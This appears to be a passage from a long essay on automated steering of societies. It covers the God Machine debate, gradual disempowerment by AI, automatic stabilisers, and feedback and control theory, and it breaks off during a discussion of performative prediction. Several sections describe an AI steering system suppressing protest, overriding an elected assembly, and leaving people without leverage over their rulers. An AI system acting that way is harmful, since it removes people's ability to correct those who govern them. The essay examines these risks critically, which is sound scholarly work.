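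Harris seems to be right about the passport. Frankfurt's case supports the view that people can be responsible for a choice when they had no alternative, but it doesn't show that they had one. Persson and Savulescu came close to conceding this in a further reply, *Enharrisment*, where they accept that the God Machine undermines freedom but argue that other values, such as well-being, might justify it. The remaining disagreement is about how much the freedom to commit murder is worth, and most people would probably say very little. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the wider debate, quotes the philosopher David DeGrazia's warning that "we should not exaggerate the value of freedom".

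Harris's worry that the machine would not keep to its task is harder to answer. He argues that a machine able to make moral distinctions would have to think for itself, so it might conclude that pleasure leads people into temptation and arrange for all future children to be born blind.

Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review the machine regularly and move borderline acts between a forbidden list and a permitted one. Some entries would be permanent, including the bans on killing and torturing innocent people. If members were about to change a permanent entry, the machine would intervene in their decision too. Persson and Savulescu accept this limit on democracy, and cite Hitler's rise to power in 1933 as a reminder that democracies can make terrible mistakes.

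Sparrow applies Pettit's test and concludes that the God Machine takes away people's freedom altogether, since a technique that can block a murder can also control any other motive. This conclusion is too strong if the machine cannot go beyond its lists. But somebody would have to write the permanent entries before the machine was switched on, and the machine would stop every later assembly from correcting a mistake in them.

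### From murder to unrest

The case for the God Machine becomes much weaker if the machine prevents unrest instead of murder. Nearly everyone agrees that murder is wrong, and every murder has a victim. Unrest includes looting, but it also includes strikes, marches and a flood of furious posts about a landlord. People usually judge these by whether they think the anger is justified.

Suppose 3,000 tenants in the invented city are planning a rent strike, and the system detects from their messages that twelve of them do nearly all the organising. Cutting everyone's rent by 50 euros would cost 150,000 euros a month. Offering each of the twelve 200 euros a month to move to a better flat across town would cost 2,400. The system makes the cheaper offer, all twelve accept, and the strike never happens. Nobody is harmed, and the twelve are better off. The other 2,988 tenants still pay the same rent,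 and the council, seeing a calm district, concludes that rents are acceptable.

People whom a machine prevents from committing murder can still complain about the machine, but if it prevents protest, they lose one of the main ways of telling their rulers that it is set wrongly. Persson and Savulescu's scheme could guard against this by putting peaceful protest on the permanently permitted list. But a system rated on how few emergency calls the city receives would score better without protests, so the people responsible for its rating would have a constant incentive to leave protest off the list.

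Sparrow also points out that a technology for changing motives is more likely to make people docile than moral, because docility is much easier to produce than a disposition to act for the right reasons. This argument doesn't require a city to tolerate riots, which can kill people and have often targeted minorities. Police can treat violence as a crime without anyone making calm itself a goal.

### When institutions stop needing people

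People also influence their rulers by being useful to them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions serve human interests not only because people vote and choose what to buy, but also, less visibly, because institutions need people. A government that wants a strong economy has to educate its workers and keep them healthy, whether or not it cares about them. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy.

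AI could gradually remove this need. If it does most of the work, most taxes will come from the profits of automated firms, and a state will lose less by neglecting schools. AI could also replace the soldiers and officials whose possible disobedience limited past dictators. Suppose a strike by all the residents of the invented city would once have cut its revenue by 80 percent. If automated firms pay most of the taxes, the same strike might cut revenue by only 10 percent, and the council could wait for it to end.

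Kulveit and colleagues stress that nobody has to plan this. Firms and states that keep people in charge may lose to competitors that do not. The obvious remedy is for the state to tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. This would replace the lost wages but make people dependent on a government over which they no longer had economic leverage. That government might also be able to predict protests and stop them early, which would remove a check on power that has existed for thousands of years.

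In the milder version of their scenario, crime falls, public services improve and elections continue, but politicians increasingly rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and even what the existing law is. A successful steering system could look much like this, and the problem would not show up in charts of jobs and emergency calls.

The evidence for this argument is historical and rests partly on analogy. Kulveit and colleagues cite "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to depend less on their citizens and respond less to them. But Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy, probably because it was one before it found oil. Rich countries also spend heavily on retired people, whose labour they no longer need, although pensioners vote and workers expect to become pensioners. So dependence on citizens is unlikely to be the only thing that keeps institutions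 responsive. Without it, responsiveness would have to depend more on elections, courts and habit.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario contains only feedback that makes matters worse, whereas in reality people would notice what was happening, argue about what it meant and organise against it. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. On this view, serious social conflict over AI is likely long before any slow decline is complete.

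This is a fair criticism of a forecast in which society drifts into disaster almost without a struggle. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, but they expect companies that profit from AI to use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Jedlička's objection is less reassuring if an AI system steers society, because a system built to keep society calm would suppress the conflict that is supposed to correct society's course. People would have a much better chance of stopping such a system before it was working than afterwards.

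### Laws and markets already steer people

Defenders of steering can point out that nobody lives free of outside influence. Savulescu and Persson say that people are not free to commit serious crimes even now, because the law forbids them. They also compare the God Machine to a social contract, which restricts everyone's freedom without enslaving anyone. Hayek's example of the tin price shows that markets change people's behaviour too.

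Laws differ from hidden steering because people can read them, challenge them in court and, if necessary, break them. In 1955 Rosa Parks broke the segregation rules on a bus in Montgomery, Alabama, by refusing to give up her seat. Her arrest set off a boycott, and a court case soon ended segregation on the city's buses. Persson and Savulescu acknowledge that their machine goes further than the law by making the forbidden act impossible. That may be acceptable for murder, but a similar machine enforcing Montgomery's rules would have made Parks give up her seat, and she might have believed that she wanted to.

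In a market, the manufacturer who pays more for tin is not at the mercy of anyone who could single him out. A tenant in a town with only one landlord is at that landlord's mercy, which is also objectionable on Pettit's account. The comparison with laws and markets therefore refutes the claim that any outside influence destroys self-government, but it does not justify hidden, discretionary steering. If a social media company already arranges what residents read in order to change how they behave, the same objection applies to the company.

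### Can a people bind itself?

Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. Sparrow accepts that people may restrict their own later choices in this way, within limits. Pettit gives the example of someone who hands a friend the key to the drinks cupboard and asks them to return it only at a day's notice. The friend interferes with the drinker's choices but does not dominate the drinker, who set the terms and can end the arrangement.

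*Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* makes the stricter argument that directly altering someone's moral emotions undermines their self-determination even if they consent, because it bypasses their reasoning and makes them a passive recipient. This seems to rule out too much. A man who thinks carefully about his temper and decides to take a drug for it has used his reason to make that choice, even if the drug itself bypasses it.

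Consent is a harder problem for a whole people than for Ulysses, because a steering system also binds people who never agreed to it. If 60 percent of the invented city's 700,000 voters approve the system, the other 280,000 voters live under it without having agreed. Thirty years later, many residents will be people who were children or not yet born at the time of the vote. Constitutions raise the same difficulty, and the usual answer is that later generations can amend them.

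Consent can therefore justify steering only if people can withdraw it and the system does not influence how they decide. A referendum would be poor evidence of consent if the system had arranged the voters' news feeds for months beforehand. Letting individuals leave would not be enough either if they would lose their job or their home by leaving. Proposals that let citizens choose the targets are partly an attempt to meet these conditions.

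### Security as a part of freedom

The strongest reply to the charge of tyranny is Walter Cannon's, that people in need are not truly free. A murder victim has no freedom left, and a mother with two jobs and no childcare is unlikely to attend a council meeting. Anyone who values self-government therefore has a reason to want people to be safe, housed and fed. This is a good argument for keeping some conditions above a minimum, but not for managing people's opinions or their willingness to protest.

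It also matters how people get their security. Suppose two residents each receive 300 euros a month toward their rent. One has a legal right to the money and can sue if it does not arrive. The other receives it because the system calculates each week that paying her helps keep the city stable. They are equally well off, but only the first can safely organise a rent strike. The first resident's legal right also makes the city harder to regulate, since the system cannot redirect that 300 euros when a factory closes across town. A city that wants its residents to be able to oppose it must accept somewhat less precise control over its employment figures.

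## The proposal to automate only the limits and let citizens choose the targets

A middle position between full steering and none would have an automated system keep a few vital quantities, such as household income or the supply of clean water, within wide bounds. Citizens would set and revise the bounds, and the system would not intervene while the quantities stayed within them. This way, a city can protect its residents from the worst outcomes without precisely controlling its employment figures.

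Suppose the residents of the invented city vote that no household should have less than 900 euros a month after rent. The rule for the correction then becomes

u = K(L − y) if y is below L, and u = 0 otherwise

where u is the monthly payment, L is the limit of 900, y is what the household has without help, and K is the gain. If K is 1, a household with 650 euros receives 250 and reaches the limit exactly. But it would gain nothing by earning another 100, because its payment would fall by 100. If K is 0.8, the household keeps 20 of every extra 100 it earns, but it receives only 200 and ends up with 850, which is less than the residents voted for. The city could avoid both problems by also paying some households above the limit, at greater cost. So even a single limit requires a political decision about how much to spend and how strongly to reward work.

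### Taxes and benefits that adjust by themselves

Governments have run something close to this for decades through "automatic stabilisers", which are taxes and benefits that change with people's incomes under existing law, without a new decision. Tumino (2019), in *The role of automatic stabilisers in the EU business cycle*, gives a simple example. A worker earns 100, pays 20 percent in tax and keeps 80. If her earnings halve to 50, she pays 10 and keeps 40. She has lost 50 in earnings but only 40 in income after tax, so the government has absorbed a fifth of the loss.

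A progressive tax absorbs more. If the first 50 is tax-free and the rate above that is 40 percent, the same worker again starts by paying 20 and keeping 80. When her earnings fall to 50, she pays no tax, so her take-home pay falls by only 30 and the government absorbs 40 percent of the lost earnings. If she loses her job and receives a benefit of 45, the government absorbs 65 percent. It pays for this largely by borrowing. *The role of automatic stabilizers in the U.S. business cycle* (McKay and Reis, 2015) cites an official estimate that stabilisers accounted for $386 billion of the American deficit of $1,089 billion in 2012.

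None of this needs AI, or even a measurement of the whole economy. The tax office has to know what the worker earned, and the benefits office has to know that she lost her job, so Hayek's objection to central planning is much weaker here. The worker also has a legal right to her benefit.

Automatic stabilisers absorb a large share of lost income. Dolls, Fuest and Peichl (2012), in *Automatic stabilizers and economic crisis*, calculated that stabilisers would absorb 38 percent of a proportional fall in everyone's income in the European Union and 32 percent in the United States. For a rise in unemployment, the figures were 47 and 34 percent. In an earlier version of the paper (2010), they reported much weaker stabilisers in Eastern and Southern Europe than in Central and Northern Europe, and found no sign that countries with weak stabilisers compensated with larger emergency spending.

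Newer estimates for Europe are similar. *The Extent and Composition of Automatic Stabilization in EU Countries* (2023) gives an average of 41.3 percent for 2019. Bornukova and Riera Mallol (2026) simulated job losses in all 27 member states and found that taxes and benefits absorb about 44 percent of the lost income, ranging from 17 percent in Bulgaria to 61 percent in Belgium. Taxes and social contributions account for 70 percent of this on average, but the poorest fifth of households depend mainly on benefits, so a country with a good average can still protect its poorest households weakly. All these studies apply real tax and benefit rules to a hypothetical shock, so they show what the rules would pay out but not how people would respond.

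### Steadier households, much the same economy

Protecting each household's income may do little to steady the economy as a whole. In a model of the American economy, McKay and Reis cut unemployment and poverty benefits by 80 percent, replaced the progressive income tax with a flat one, and reduced several other taxes. The variance of national output, which measures how widely it swings, fell by about 2 percent. The variance of consumption rose by 12 percent, but this increase disappeared when they held government purchases constant.

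The effect on output is small partly because the central bank in the model already does most of the stabilising. McKay and Reis also simulated a slump in which interest rates had reached zero and the bank could not cut them further. Output then fell by 4 percent with the stabilisers and by 5 percent without them. The difference was bigger for households with little wealth, whose consumption fell by nearly 10 percent with the stabilisers and 15 percent without them.

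Benefits also stabilised output more than taxes did. When McKay and Reis cut only the benefits, the variance of output rose by 6 percent. They later calculated that taking the business cycle into account raises the best level of American unemployment benefit by 13 percentage points of a worker's former wage, according to Equitable Growth's *Optimal Automatic Stabilizers*.

In the first study, removing the stabilisers hurt poorer households, on average, as much as losing 15 percent of their consumption, while richer households gained nearly as much. Redistribution and insurance against personal misfortune accounted for almost all of this effect, and a calmer business cycle for very little. The result comes from a model, and stabilisers looked less effective when McKay and Reis let benefits discourage people from looking for work. It still fits the middle position well, because it suggests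 that a society can protect people from severe losses without holding its economy still.

Governments' record of changing the settings is less reassuring. In *Fiscal Consolidation and Automatic Stabilization*, Dolls, Fuest and colleagues (2020) measured the combined effect of automatic rules and new tax and benefit laws. Together, these absorbed 48 percent of income shocks in the euro zone in 2008 but only 24 percent in 2011, as governments turned from supporting incomes to reducing deficits. In some of the countries hit hardest by the crisis, the changes increased people's losses. Voters and their representatives can therefore lower a floor just when people are about to need it. Forbidding such changes would protect the floor, but it would also take a large part of the budget out of democratic control. A delay of a year or two before any cut takes effect might be a reasonable compromise.

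### Beer's designed freedom

Stafford Beer defended a version of this position in *Designing Freedom*, a series of lectures he gave on Canadian radio in 1973. He argued that schools, hospitals and governments had developed when the world changed more slowly. After a shock, an institution needs time to settle, which Beer called its relaxation time. If a benefits office takes six weeks to deal with the claims from one factory closure and a factory closes every four weeks, the office never catches up.

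An institution in this position tends to protect itself by reducing the variety of the people it deals with, through forms, fixed categories and rules without exceptions. Beer thought managers were using computers to reinforce this habit. He wanted computers to help people handle their own problems locally, as he had tried to do in Chile's factories. The centre would restrict a part of the system only when that part's actions endangered the whole. On this view, regulation can increase freedom, because people who can solve their own problems need fewer orders from above.

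The weak point is the phrase "endangered the whole", because somebody has to decide what counts as a danger. A region that stops sharing its water might qualify, and a government could easily claim that a transport strike does too. Letting citizens vote on the limits in advance would at least stop the centre from inventing a new danger whenever it wanted to intervene.

### Set-points that move

A regulator could also shift its targets as conditions change. Biologists call this allostasis, or stability through change. Blood pressure, for example, falls during sleep and rises during exercise, and a body that held it at one level all day would function badly.

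Khan (2025), in *[Social] Allostasis*, tested the idea in a simulation of six artificial animals that needed food and company. One group had fixed set-points, including an energy level of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. A second group had a signal modelled on the stress hormone cortisol, which rose when food was scarce or the animal's needs went unmet. As the signal rose, the energy set-point fell, though never below 0.5. It drifted back toward 0.7 once the signal settled. A third group also had a signal modelled on oxytocin, which rose after friendly contact and usually made the animals slower to become stressed and aggressive.

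Khan ran each group 24 times in each of three worlds. The first always had four items of food. In the second, the supply fell gradually from four items to one and then recovered. In the third and harshest, it jumped between four and one. On average, animals with a movable energy set-point lived 13 percent longer than those with a fixed one, and those that also responded to friendly contact lived 29 percent longer. The advantage grew as the food supply became more variable.

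The third group also stayed closer to its set-points than the first, but this is weaker evidence, because an animal that lowers its target from 0.7 to 0.5 may get closer to it without eating anything. The survival figures do not have this problem, since Khan counted an animal as alive as long as it had any energy left.

A toy model like this can show that a fixed target is not always the safest choice and suggest why, but it cannot measure how much a society would gain from movable targets. Khan's simulated animals were identical apart from rank, and they could not lie about their hunger or lobby for a different set-point. Khan also points out that constant adjustment wears down real bodies, an effect the model leaves out.

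The simulation also omits the hardest political problem, which is that the people in government who lower a minimum income during a slump seldom live on it. In the simulation, each animal that lowered its target was the one that went without food. The simulation's outer bounds may be a better model for policy than its moving target, because Khan fixed them beforehand and no amount of stress could push the target below 0.5.

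### Conditions for a safer design

Critics of steering describe failures that suggest conditions a limited system should meet. Nobody has tested all of these conditions together on a society.

- Each problem should have its own loop. Cristianini and Scantamburlo describe a trial in the Chinese county of Suining that gave every citizen 1,000 points. A drunk-driving conviction cost 50 and having a child without permission cost 35, and the total affected access to jobs, loans and basic welfare. With separate loops, a driving offence could not cost a family its rent support.
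- Every limit, and every permission to use data, should have an expiry date. Otherwise a rule that suited one generation stays in force because nobody gets round to repealing it. If the 900-euro limit lapsed after five years, the council would have to defend it or change it.
- People should be able to override the system. This guards against a proxy that has stopped measuring what it should. Since a board cannot check thousands of adjustments a week, it needs the power to stop a whole loop and fall back on a simple published rule.
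- Anyone who loses something should be able to appeal to a person who can reverse the decision. Uber may cut off drivers whose average rating falls below 4.6 out of 5, and some drivers put up with abusive passengers to avoid a bad review.
- Residents should be able to leave without losing their legal minimum, so that the operator cannot use their dependence against them. Estonia keeps public records in separate databases and logs access to them, but its citizens cannot opt out of the identity card that links their records.
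- Several regulators should work side by side, so that one faulty model does not harm everybody. If two districts used different methods to meet the same limit, residents could compare the results.

Some of these conditions conflict. A minimum income depends on taxes, so the right to leave cannot let rich residents stop paying them. Competing regulators can also interfere with each other. If two systems each respond in full to the same fall in employment, the city gets twice the correction it needs.

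Cristianini and Scantamburlo describe a dilemma that affects appeals. If the operator publishes its formula, people can game it, but if the operator keeps it secret, people cannot work out what to do. For a minimum income, publishing the formula seems clearly better. Some households will hide earnings and cost the city money, but a family that cannot find out why its payment stopped has no real way to appeal.

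### Whether limits stay limited

Opponents of the middle position can reply that a system built to enforce limits will not be confined to that purpose, because once the city has a record of every household's income and rent, officials will think of other uses for it. Employers, landlords and utility companies, for example, now ask for credit checks that were meant for lenders. In Germany, Cristianini and Scantamburlo report, people who want to rent a home have to show a rating from the credit agency Schufa, and living in a low-rent neighbourhood can lower that rating. Each new use may look sensible by itself, but opting out becomes harder as more organisations rely on the system.

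Defenders can answer that automatic stabilisers have not grown in this way. Unemployment benefit has existed for about a century without being used to manage what people read. Bornukova and Riera Mallol found that its contribution in Europe had declined on average over the past decade, while that of social assistance and housing benefits had risen. Cost probably explains the difference, since extending a benefit takes money that a finance ministry would rather keep, whereas using an existing database for a new purpose costs almost nothing. The reply therefore works better for payments than for data, and the limits on data would need the stricter law. The city could, for instance, delete each household's record once the appeal period had ended.

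### Who chooses the measurements

The other main objection is that citizens can choose targets only from among the things somebody has decided to measure. If the city's ballot asks residents to set a minimum income, they can vote for 800 or 1,000 euros, but not for less loneliness or more time with their children unless those are on the ballot too. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, warn that a data-driven society may neglect friendship, trust, freedom and creativity because they are hard to measure. They add that there is no established science for deciding which goal a society should optimise.

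Even the definition of income can decide who receives a payment. Suppose a retired couple has 700 euros a month and 200,000 euros in savings. They receive a payment if the system counts only income, but probably not if it also counts savings. A statistician who chose between these definitions before the vote could affect more households than the voters did by moving the limit from 900 to 950.

One argument for the proposal is that a system of limits needs few measurements, so voters can examine each one. It can also leave friendship alone, which a system that maximised a score for social well-being could not. Pournaras and colleagues want citizens to help design such systems, and think top-down control wastes the new solutions people find when they deliberate. Their main example is the Swiss city of Aarau, where a fairer voting method led to more winning projects and better representation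 of voters. The example is small and concerns choosing projects rather than setting limits for an automated system, but it suggests that the method of counting votes needs as much scrutiny as the statistics. AI could help draft the options, as in an experiment where an AI learned a redistribution rule that people voted for.

The city could go further and let residents put new measurements on the ballot. For example, carers might collect 5,000 signatures to have unpaid care counted as work. Officials would still decide whether a night at home with a sleeping patient counts as eight hours or none, but they would have to publish the decision, and the carers could challenge it before the vote.

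## Does corrective feedback calm a system made of people?

A minimum income, a hiring subsidy and Beer's alerts all rely on correction to bring a quantity back toward its target or limit. This usually works in a heated room, but in an economy or a city it can also make the swings larger, because the correction comes late or is the wrong size, or because people change their behaviour once they know what the regulator is watching.

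### Acting on old data

Let x be the deviation from target, for instance the number of percentage points by which employment is above or below 95 percent, and let k be the strength of the correction. If the regulator acts on current data, then

next x = (1 − k) × current x

With k = 1, the deviation disappears in one step, and with k = 0.5 it halves at each step. Even k = 1.2 does little harm, since a deviation of 1 becomes −0.2 and then 0.04.

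If the data are one period old, the rule becomes

next x = current x − k × previous x

Suppose employment has been one point too high for two periods and k = 1. The regulator removes the point, which brings x to 0. In the next period it reacts to the old reading of 1, removes another point, and pushes x down to −1. x then cycles endlessly through 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0. At k = 0.25 the deviation shrinks smoothly, from 1 to 0.75, 0.5, 0.31 and 0.19. Between 0.25 and 1 it overshoots but eventually settles. Above 1 the swings keep growing, so a strength of 1.2, which was harmless with current data, now gives 1, 1, −0.2, −1.4, −1.16, 0.52, 1.91 and so on.

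The regulator has to correct more gently as the delay grows. In this model, k must stay below 2 with current data, below 1 with data one period old, and below about 0.15 with data ten periods old.

Milton Friedman, quoted in Okun's *Fiscal-Monetary Activism* (1972), distinguished three delays in economic policy: the time it takes to recognise that action is needed, the time it takes to act, and the time it takes for the action to have an effect. AI could cut the first two from months to hours. It would shorten the third much less, because a firm that receives a hiring subsidy still has to advertise the job, interview people and wait for the successful applicant to leave another employer. If that takes 90 days and the system corrects every day, then by the same arithmetic it can safely remove less than 2 percent of the deviation a day. Daily data would therefore be dangerous if the system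 used it to try to remove the whole deviation each day.

A better regulator would track corrections that had not yet taken effect and subtract them from the next one. This would end the cycle in the example. But it works only if the regulator can predict roughly how large each effect will be and when it will arrive, and Friedman complained that the delays are variable as well as long.

Okun describes a related danger, which the economists William Poole and Robert Holbrook had analysed. Many policies have a bigger effect in their second quarter than in their first. Suppose a spending cut of 1 lowers output by 1 immediately and by 2 in the next quarter. If the government uses it to cancel a one-quarter boom, it then needs a stimulus of 2 to cancel the after-effect, a cut of 4 to cancel the after-effect of that, and so on. Output stays on target, but the policy swings double in size every quarter.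 Okun, who favoured active policy, did not think this was a serious obstacle, because planning in nine-month periods would remove the problem in every real example he knew. That remedy makes the regulator slower, though most people hope AI will make it faster.

### How good the timing has to be

In an essay published in 1953, Friedman worked out how accurate a policy's timing must be before it does any good. Let X be the fluctuation in national income without the policy and Y the fluctuation that the policy adds. Their standard deviations, which measure the typical size of the swings, are σX and σY, and ρ is the correlation between them. Then

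variance of income = σX² + σY² + 2ρσXσY

and the policy reduces the variance only if

ρ < −σY/(2σX)

Suppose σX is 10 and σY is 5, so the variance without the policy is 100. The policy lowers the variance only if the correlation between its effects and the original swings is below −0.25. At −0.2, the policy pushes in the right direction more often than not but still raises the variance to 105. At −0.5, it lowers the variance to 75. A policy uncorrelated with the original swings would raise it to 125.

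The size of the policy also matters. With a correlation of −0.5, doubling σY to 10 brings the variance back up to 100, which cancels the benefit. With a correlation of only −0.2, a small policy with σY = 2 would still lower the variance from 100 to 96. Poor timing is therefore a reason to make the policy smaller, but not necessarily to abandon it.

*Why Did Milton Friedman Win the Nobel Prize?* calls this analysis Friedman's most important contribution to the subject and says that economists have paid it little attention since 1976. Friedman came to rely more on evidence about delays. *The Importance of Stable Money* (Bordo and Schwartz, 1983) explains that he doubted officials knew enough to satisfy the conditions on timing and size, and that he expected them to give in to political pressure. He wanted a law requiring the quantity of money to grow at a steady rate, whatever the economy was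 doing.

Economists have tested this advice by simulating how an economy would have behaved under a fixed rule. The results collected by Bordo and Schwartz, who favour a rule, are mixed. Friedman found that a rule would have done better than American officials did between the world wars. Most studies found that the officials did better than a rule would have from the Second World War to the mid-1960s. A study of nine industrial countries from the late 1960s to the late 1970s again favoured the rule. So the same kind of institution seems to have calmed the economy in one period and disturbed it in another.

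The case for leaving the economy alone also depends on whether it settles by itself. *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* (2020) states this condition in terms of the share of a deviation that survives from one period to the next. At 90 percent, the deviation fades without help and feedback can only speed this up, but at 110 percent it grows until something stops it. A correction equal to 50 percent of the deviation would cut the 110 percent to 60, while a fixed rule would leave it unchanged. In a bank run or a spiral of falling prices, a late and clumsy correction may be much better than none.

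An AI whose better forecasts moved the correlation from −0.2 to −0.5 would turn a harmful policy into a useful one, but it would be hard to tell whether it had. *The Correlation between Targets and Instruments* (Peston, 1972) shows that when a regulator works perfectly, its actions have no correlation with the results in the next period. In the invented city, the subsidy would go up and down while employment hardly moved, and a statistician might conclude that the subsidy was useless. To learn its effect, the city would have to vary it deliberately, for example by randomly assigning different subsidies to similar districts.

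Peston also separates two meanings of "destabilising", which are raising the variance and making the swings grow without end. In one version of his model, 80 percent of each deviation carries over to the next period, and a new shock with a variance of 1 arrives each period. Without any policy, the variance is 2.8. A correction of 0.8 times the deviation cancels the carry-over and lowers the variance to 1, which is the minimum because nobody can foresee the new shock. A correction of 1.6 puts the variance back at 2.8, and one of 1.7 raises it to 5.3, so a system can do a good deal of harm while the swings remain limited. Above 1.8, the swings grow without end.

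### When the regulator does not know its own strength

The economist William Brainard showed in 1967 how cautious a regulator should be if it is unsure what its actions do. In Okun's summary, the regulator should close only a fraction of the expected gap:

fraction = 1/(1 + V²)

V measures uncertainty about the subsidy's effect, as the standard deviation of that effect divided by its expected size. In the invented city, the gap was 2.5 points and the rule called for 100 million euros. The best amount falls to 80 million if V is 0.5, and to 20 million if V is 2 because the city has hardly ever used such a subsidy.

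Uncertainty about the shock itself doesn't call for the same caution. If the city doesn't know whether a factory will close, it should act as if its best forecast were certain, provided that the forecast error would be the same whatever the city did. So an AI that predicts events well but doesn't know what its own policies cause should still act cautiously. AI could lower V by learning from many small trials. But Okun mentions Edward Prescott's point that large policy changes are more informative than small ones, which gives a regulator that wants to learn a reason to act more strongly than Brainard's formula implies. In a city, any harm from these larger changes would fall on residents.

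Okun concluded that this kind of uncertainty justifies only a small step toward fixed rules, since a regulator should usually still close most of the gap. He also recommended using several policies together, because their errors partly cancel if they are unrelated. His advice seems right for familiar tools such as income tax, but it is less reassuring for steering a news feed, where V might be very large and nobody has decades of records to estimate it from.

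### The price of damping

Engineers know of another limit, which remains even when the regulator understands the system perfectly. Hendrik Bode, an American engineer, published it in 1945. Suppose a disturbance rises and falls regularly with frequency ω. The sensitivity S(ω) is the size of its effect with feedback divided by the size of its effect without feedback. A value below 1 means that the feedback damps the disturbance, and a value above 1 means that it amplifies it. Bode's integral is

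∫ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0, taken over all frequencies from zero to infinity

A regulator that damps disturbances at some frequencies must amplify them at others. Because the logarithms of ½ and 2 are equal and opposite, a regulator that halves disturbances over one range of frequencies must double them over an equally wide range, or amplify them less over a wider one.

The result holds for a system that is linear, meaning that twice the push gives twice the response, and whose properties do not change over time. The system must be stable both with and without the feedback. The loop's response to very fast signals must fall at least as quickly as the inverse square of the frequency, as it does in most physical equipment. If the system is unstable without feedback, the integral is greater than zero, so there is more amplification than damping.

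A version of this law applies to the delay example, which moves in steps. If each step is a week and k is 0.5, a disturbance that rises and falls over 60 weeks shrinks to about 21 percent of its uncorrected size, but one that rises and falls over six weeks doubles. With k at 0.25, the slow disturbance shrinks only to 41 percent, while the fast one grows by a third. With k at 1, the amplification at six weeks becomes infinite, which is the endless six-step cycle described earlier.

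This trade-off can still be worthwhile. If a city suffers mainly from long recessions and seldom from six-week swings, stronger correction will make it calmer overall. The integral is only a reason to check which disturbances the system makes worse.

The integral suggests a limit on regulating societies but doesn't prove one, because doubling a subsidy rarely doubles hiring and a city's economy doesn't keep the same properties for decades. People also look ahead, unlike the parts of an amplifier. In a linear system, faster AI would let a regulator spread the amplification over a wider range of frequencies, where it might do little damage, but would not let the regulator eliminate it. Foresight would help more. If a factory gives six months' notice of its closure, the city can start retraining workers before employment falls. The integral doesn't cover this because the city isn't responding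 to a measured deviation.

### When people respond to the measure

Unlike a radiator controlled by a thermostat, people in a feedback system can have a reason to distort the measurement. Suppose the invented city wants fewer than 400 emergency calls a week, and a police station whose superiors judge it by that number receives 600. Its officers could meet the target by sending just over 200 callers to an ordinary enquiry line. The system would then report success, although nothing on the streets had changed.

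The British economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975, while advising the Bank of England. He observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials try to use it for control. British officials had relied on past relationships between interest rates and the money supply that had stopped holding. Goodhart's law is now better known in a broader form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

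*Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, examines this in detail through interviews at American law schools. *U.S. News & World Report* ranked the schools partly by their students' entrance test scores and their graduates' success in finding work. Some schools moved applicants with low scores into part-time programmes, whose students were not then counted in the rankings. Some gave their unemployed graduates temporary jobs. Schools also moved scholarship money from students who needed it to students with high scores, which changed who could afford to attend. The rankings also partly confirmed themselves, because they included a reputation survey whose respondents often knew little about a distant school except its previous rank.

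This is evidence from a real institution, though rankings are a much looser form of control than a steering system. The magazine could not fine a school or alter its budget, yet schools still reorganised themselves around its formula. A system that controlled rents and jobs would give people much stronger reasons to adapt to its measure. Its designers could not solve this by asking people to ignore the measure, because incentives work only if people respond to them.

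AI would reduce the crude kinds of gaming. A system that could read the transcript of every call would probably detect that 200 reports of fighting had gone to the enquiry line. It could also combine many measures, which are harder to manipulate together than one. But the police station could use AI too, and the scholarships would be a problem even for a system that detected all falsified data, because those schools really did admit students with higher scores. Only somebody who cared about poorer applicants would have called that a failure.

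### When people expect the policy

A second problem arises even when nobody games the system. In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas argued that governments could not safely use past data to predict the effects of a new policy, because people had made their past decisions under the old one. When the policy changes, people's decisions change, and so do the relationships found in the past data.

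The standard example is the Phillips curve, the observation that unemployment had been low when inflation was high. Many economists in the 1960s thought governments could choose a point on this curve. Bordo and Schwartz explain why Friedman disagreed. When prices rise faster than workers expect, their wages buy less than they think, so labour is cheap and firms hire more people. Suppose unemployment is normally 5 percent, and each point of unexpected inflation lowers it by half a point. If workers expect 2 percent inflation and get 4, unemployment falls to 4 percent. When they come to expect 4 percent inflation, they ask for higher wages, and unemployment returns to 5 percent. To get it back down to 4, the government needs 6 percent inflation, then 8 percent once workers expect 6.

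In 1975, Thomas Sargent and Neil Wallace went further, with a model in which no systematic monetary policy can affect output because people learn the central bank's rule and allow for it in advance. This result depends on wages and prices adjusting immediately. But many workers sign contracts that fix their pay for a year or more, so a central bank that reacts within months can still affect output before they renegotiate. The Lucas critique is therefore a reason to expect a policy's effects to weaken or change as people learn about it, but it does not prove that the policy will have no effect.

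Expectations can even turn a correction into a cause of the problem. Okun gives the example of a tax credit for investment that the government raises in bad times. If firms see a slowdown coming and expect a bigger credit, they postpone their investments, which makes the slowdown worse. The city's hiring subsidy has the same flaw. Suppose firms were about to hire 1,000 people, but employment has started to slip and everyone knows that the subsidy will rise next month. If firms delay 300 of those hires to get the higher subsidy, the system has helped cause the drop that it then corrects. Okun thought that changes in income tax were safer, because people who expect a tax cut will, if anything, spend more straight away.

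An AI that could reason about firms' plans might foresee the delay, and a designer could avoid it by paying the subsidy for jobs that firms had already filled. But AI would also help firms work out the city's rule, and if both sides become faster, the regulator may not gain.

### Predictions that change the outcome

*Performative Prediction*, a 2020 computer science paper by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, gives this old problem a precise form. It calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, if a bank expects a borrower to default, it charges more interest, and the higher payments make a default more likely. The usual response to changing data is to retrain the model on the new data, deploy it, and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues ask when this process stabilises.

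Their answer compares two things. The sensitivity ε is how far the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. The other side of the comparison describes the loss that training tries to minimise. It has a minimum curvature γ, and β is the most that its slope can change as the data or the model changes. Retraining is certain to converge to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

and can fail to converge if ε is equal to or larger than this. For a single number and the ordinary squared error, γ/β is 1, so people's reactions must be smaller than the change in the prediction.

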